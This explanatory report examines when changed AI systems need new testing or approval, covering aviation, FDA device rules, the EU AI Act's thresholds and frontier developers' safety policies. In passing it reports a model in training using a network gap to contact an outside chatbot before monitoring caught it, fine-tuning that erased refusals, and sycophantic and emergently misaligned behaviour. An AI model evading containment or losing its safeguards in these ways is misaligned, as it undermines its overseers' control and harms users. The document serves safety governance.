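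The comparison with the old version needs a stricter standard. Lee and colleagues ask for no statistically significant degradation, but a developer can meet that standard by running a small test. A test with Kaplan's 35 harmful requests would often miss a drop of 10 points. Kaplan calculates that a developer needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a rate of 0.4% misaligned answers from one of 0.9%. The safety case should instead state the largest drop that the test could have missed and explain why a drop of that size would be acceptable. It should also compare each new version with the one that first passed, because several updates in a row can each lose a point or two and still pass.

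Lee and colleagues note that when a company builds its product on another developer's model, the developer may update the model without notice. The company then wouldn't know that it needs to re-test. It needs either a fixed version of the model or a contract that requires notice of updates.

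## When does a changed product need new approval?

Regulators differ on when a changed product needs new approval. European guidance on machine learning in aircraft first covered networks that finish learning before they enter service. In the United States, a maker of medical devices can get planned updates approved in advance. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but for general-purpose models the main criterion is how much computing an update takes. The developers of those models also have their own rules for when to retest them.

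### Aircraft that learn on the ground

In *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation*, Nguyen of NASA's Ames Research Center calls the lack of a formal certification process a major hurdle for adaptive control. He traces the problem to the lack of well-defined measures of stability and performance.

A certificate for a conventional controller can state a gain margin, but an inspector has no single margin to check for an adaptive controller. The margin depends on how fast the controller learns and what signals it receives. The MIT rule described earlier gave a stable loop if $gkR^2 < 2$, where $g$ is the learning speed and $R$ is the command. With $k = 1$ and $g = 1$, the learning speed could double before the loop became unstable if the command was 1, but could rise by only 2% if the command was 1.4. NASA avoided this problem on the Space Launch System by limiting the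 adaptive gain to the range of ordinary margins, but an airliner's manufacturer also has to convince an outside regulator.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) aimed its first guidance at an easier case, supervised off-line learning, according to NASA slides from 2021. In this kind of learning, a developer trains a network on labelled examples before anybody uses it. EASA's first regulatory proposal followed in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it includes unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Including unsupervised learning changes the data a network may learn from, but doesn't by itself allow the network to learn in flight.

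An airline can still collect data in flight and have the manufacturer retrain the network on the ground. The manufacturer must then justify the new version. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and called for assurance throughout the systems' life.

### Getting an update approved before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. The right-hand column shows what each part might contain for invented software that finds collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.

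| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| The planned modifications | Retraining on new X-rays of adults, from the same types of machine |
| The method for developing, validating and installing them | A test on images that play no part in training; each version must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs, overall and for each type of machine |
| An assessment of their impact | How retraining could make results worse for one type of machine, and how the test would show it |

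Suppose the first retrained version finds 95% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 93% for every machine. The manufacturer can install it without another submission. The next version finds 96% overall but only 89% for one machine, so it fails the plan's test and the old version stays in use. Later the manufacturer retrains the software to read X-rays of children. The plan doesn't cover that change, however good the results are, so FDA's ordinary rules determine whether it needs a new submission.

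The protection depends on the size of the test as well as the pass mark. If the test has 50 images of collapsed lungs for each machine, a version with a true detection rate of only 88% has a 27% chance of passing. With 500 images, the chance is below 1%. FDA can check this when it reviews the plan, before any updates exist.

In effect, FDA approves a fixed procedure for making new versions, much as a stability proof for an adaptive controller covers a fixed update rule. But the proof holds for every value the gain can take, while test images cover only the cases somebody collected.

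### When the EU treats an old system as a new one

The AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. Before selling such a system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against those requirements. After a "substantial modification", the system legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

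*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains when a change counts as substantial. The first assessment must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. CERRE applies this definition to software that a retailer uses to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

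| Change | What is different | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings | Purpose, data and functions | Probably |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | The people affected | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | Unclear |
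| The retailer lowers the cut-off score in the vendor's settings | Who gets through, with no change to code or training data | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the language model inside it | Accuracy, by a significant amount | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first one. Providers can therefore choose how much future change the first assessment covers. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because it determines who bears the burden of later assessments. A broad description of permitted changes saves work later, but, as in robust control, it is no more reliable than the evidence for the most extreme changes it permits.

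Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. The Act's data rules require a check for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as quoted on EASA's slides. A policing system that learns from its own patrols is a clear example. The wording fits other loops less well, because a model that learns flattery from its users' ratings may be harmful without being biased against anybody.

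The definition also applies to one product at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm limits on the ward. The provider of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients, under a plan approved in advance. Suppose one patient's score falls from 12% to 8%, and the ward system uses its tighter alarm limits only above 10%. The alarm will now sound later for that patient, although the ward system hasn't changed. The two products together may have become more dangerous even though neither has had a substantial modification.

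None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products as safety components. There are therefore no enforcement cases to show how regulators will treat the unclear rows in the table. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* says that systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an update could trigger an older system's first assessment.

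### One-third of the original training

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose and no first conformity assessment, so regulators have no baseline to compare an update with. The EU instead uses a threshold based on computing power. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, and it must document what it changed and what new training data it used.

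Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a proxy for that change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, the most capable class, or a third of $10^{23}$ for other models.

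Different rules apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later training by that developer, including fine-tuning, always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore retrain a model every month for years without legally creating a new one. Its duties, including keeping the documentation current, continue throughout, but no particular update marks the point at which old evidence stops being valid.

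The one-third threshold is far above the smallest update known to do damage. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a third would be about 5 trillion. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning the model on 100 harmless examples undid most of its refusals. If those examples averaged 200 tokens and the training went through them five times, the update used 100,000 tokens, and the threshold is about 50 million times that.

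For the largest models, the threshold is also high in absolute terms. If training the original model took $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a company could use up to $2 \times 10^{25}$ to change it without crossing the threshold. That is twice the amount at which the AI Act presumes that a newly trained model belongs to the most capable class.

The gap is narrower for sensitive uses, because a company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no weights. But that rule depends on the system's purpose, so it doesn't cover a model fine-tuned for general conversation.

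### What makes developers test again

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). So a change in what the model can reach triggers the review. The model runs in a closed environment during research, but once staff use it, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

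The middle stage can reveal problems that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. This is close to the staged approach that Bishop and colleagues proposed.

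A review between stages can't cover what happens during a stage. The weights change at every training step, so OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring instead. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a gap in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to give one.

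OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also argues for a check during the research stage, with developers required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", not yet a settled procedure.

Other triggers depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches "High" dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development too. Someone has to measure the capability first, which again raises the question of when to test.

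One approach is to reassess a product on a fixed schedule. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the AI Act covers. BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework provides for a reassessment every six months, and for a revised report when later training changes a model's capabilities.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used both compute growth and elapsed time to decide when to reassess their models. In 2024 Anthropic's policy required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies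 have since rewritten their policies, so these figures may not be current. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of tests as an element such policies share, and gives examples of testing during training and before and after deployment.

### Small changes that the triggers miss

Three experiments from earlier sections show how differently these triggers work.

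| Change | Effect | More than a third of training compute | Any change to the weights | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama on 100 harmless examples | Harmful requests answered rose from 6% to 75% | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it late |
| Letting a coding agent store strategies that worked | Refusals of malicious requests fell from 159 to 87 out of 160 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it late, if the test includes the stored strategies |
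| Switching off reasoning in a model trained partly on harmful medical advice | Its acceptable answers fell 30 points behind those of a model trained on correct advice | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it late, if the test uses the new setting |

Only scheduled reassessment covers changes that nobody reported, but it can come late. A developer who releases a version every week would put out about 26 in the six months between reassessments.

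The EU's test for high-risk systems could cover all three rows, because it depends on the effect of a change and not its size. CERRE suggests that guidelines should list changes to tools, system prompts, filters and human oversight alongside changes to the model. But a test based on effects is partly circular, because a provider has to know whether a change affects compliance before it knows whether it needs a new assessment. With a learned component, it often can't know that without running much of the assessment. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, lets manufacturers skip tests of anything a modification didn't affect. That works for a machine with a new guard rail but is harder to apply to a language model, since emergent misalignment can appear on subjects far from the training data.

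Requiring new approval for a change doesn't help if the approval tests don't check for the problem the change causes. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release but had no test for sycophancy.

### The case for simple thresholds

A company can calculate training compute in advance from the model's size and the amount of data. A regulator can check the figure against hardware records and should get roughly the same number. They are much more likely to disagree about whether a change "significantly affects performance", and a company that wants to avoid a review has a reason to conclude that it doesn't. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines under the rules they interpret, so companies need to know the threshold in advance.

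A low threshold would also require many reviewers. If developers fine-tuned 100,000 models a year and a full review took one person two weeks, reviewing them all would take about 4,000 full-time reviewers. Much of their time would go to harmless updates. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on good answers, safety barely changed.

Numerical limits and rules based on capabilities both go out of date, but changing one number is easier than rewriting a framework. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI described its own capability-based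 framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

These are good reasons to use a simple threshold for a full review, but weaker reasons to require nothing below it, because a short test can be just as simple and enforceable. If a developer had given Llama 20 harmful requests before and after the 100-example update, the model would have answered about one the first time and about 15 the second. A rule could require such a test after every change to the weights, the stored memory or the operating settings. Kaplan calculated that detecting a small rise in misaligned answers takes thousands of answers from each version, so the test would catch only large effects.
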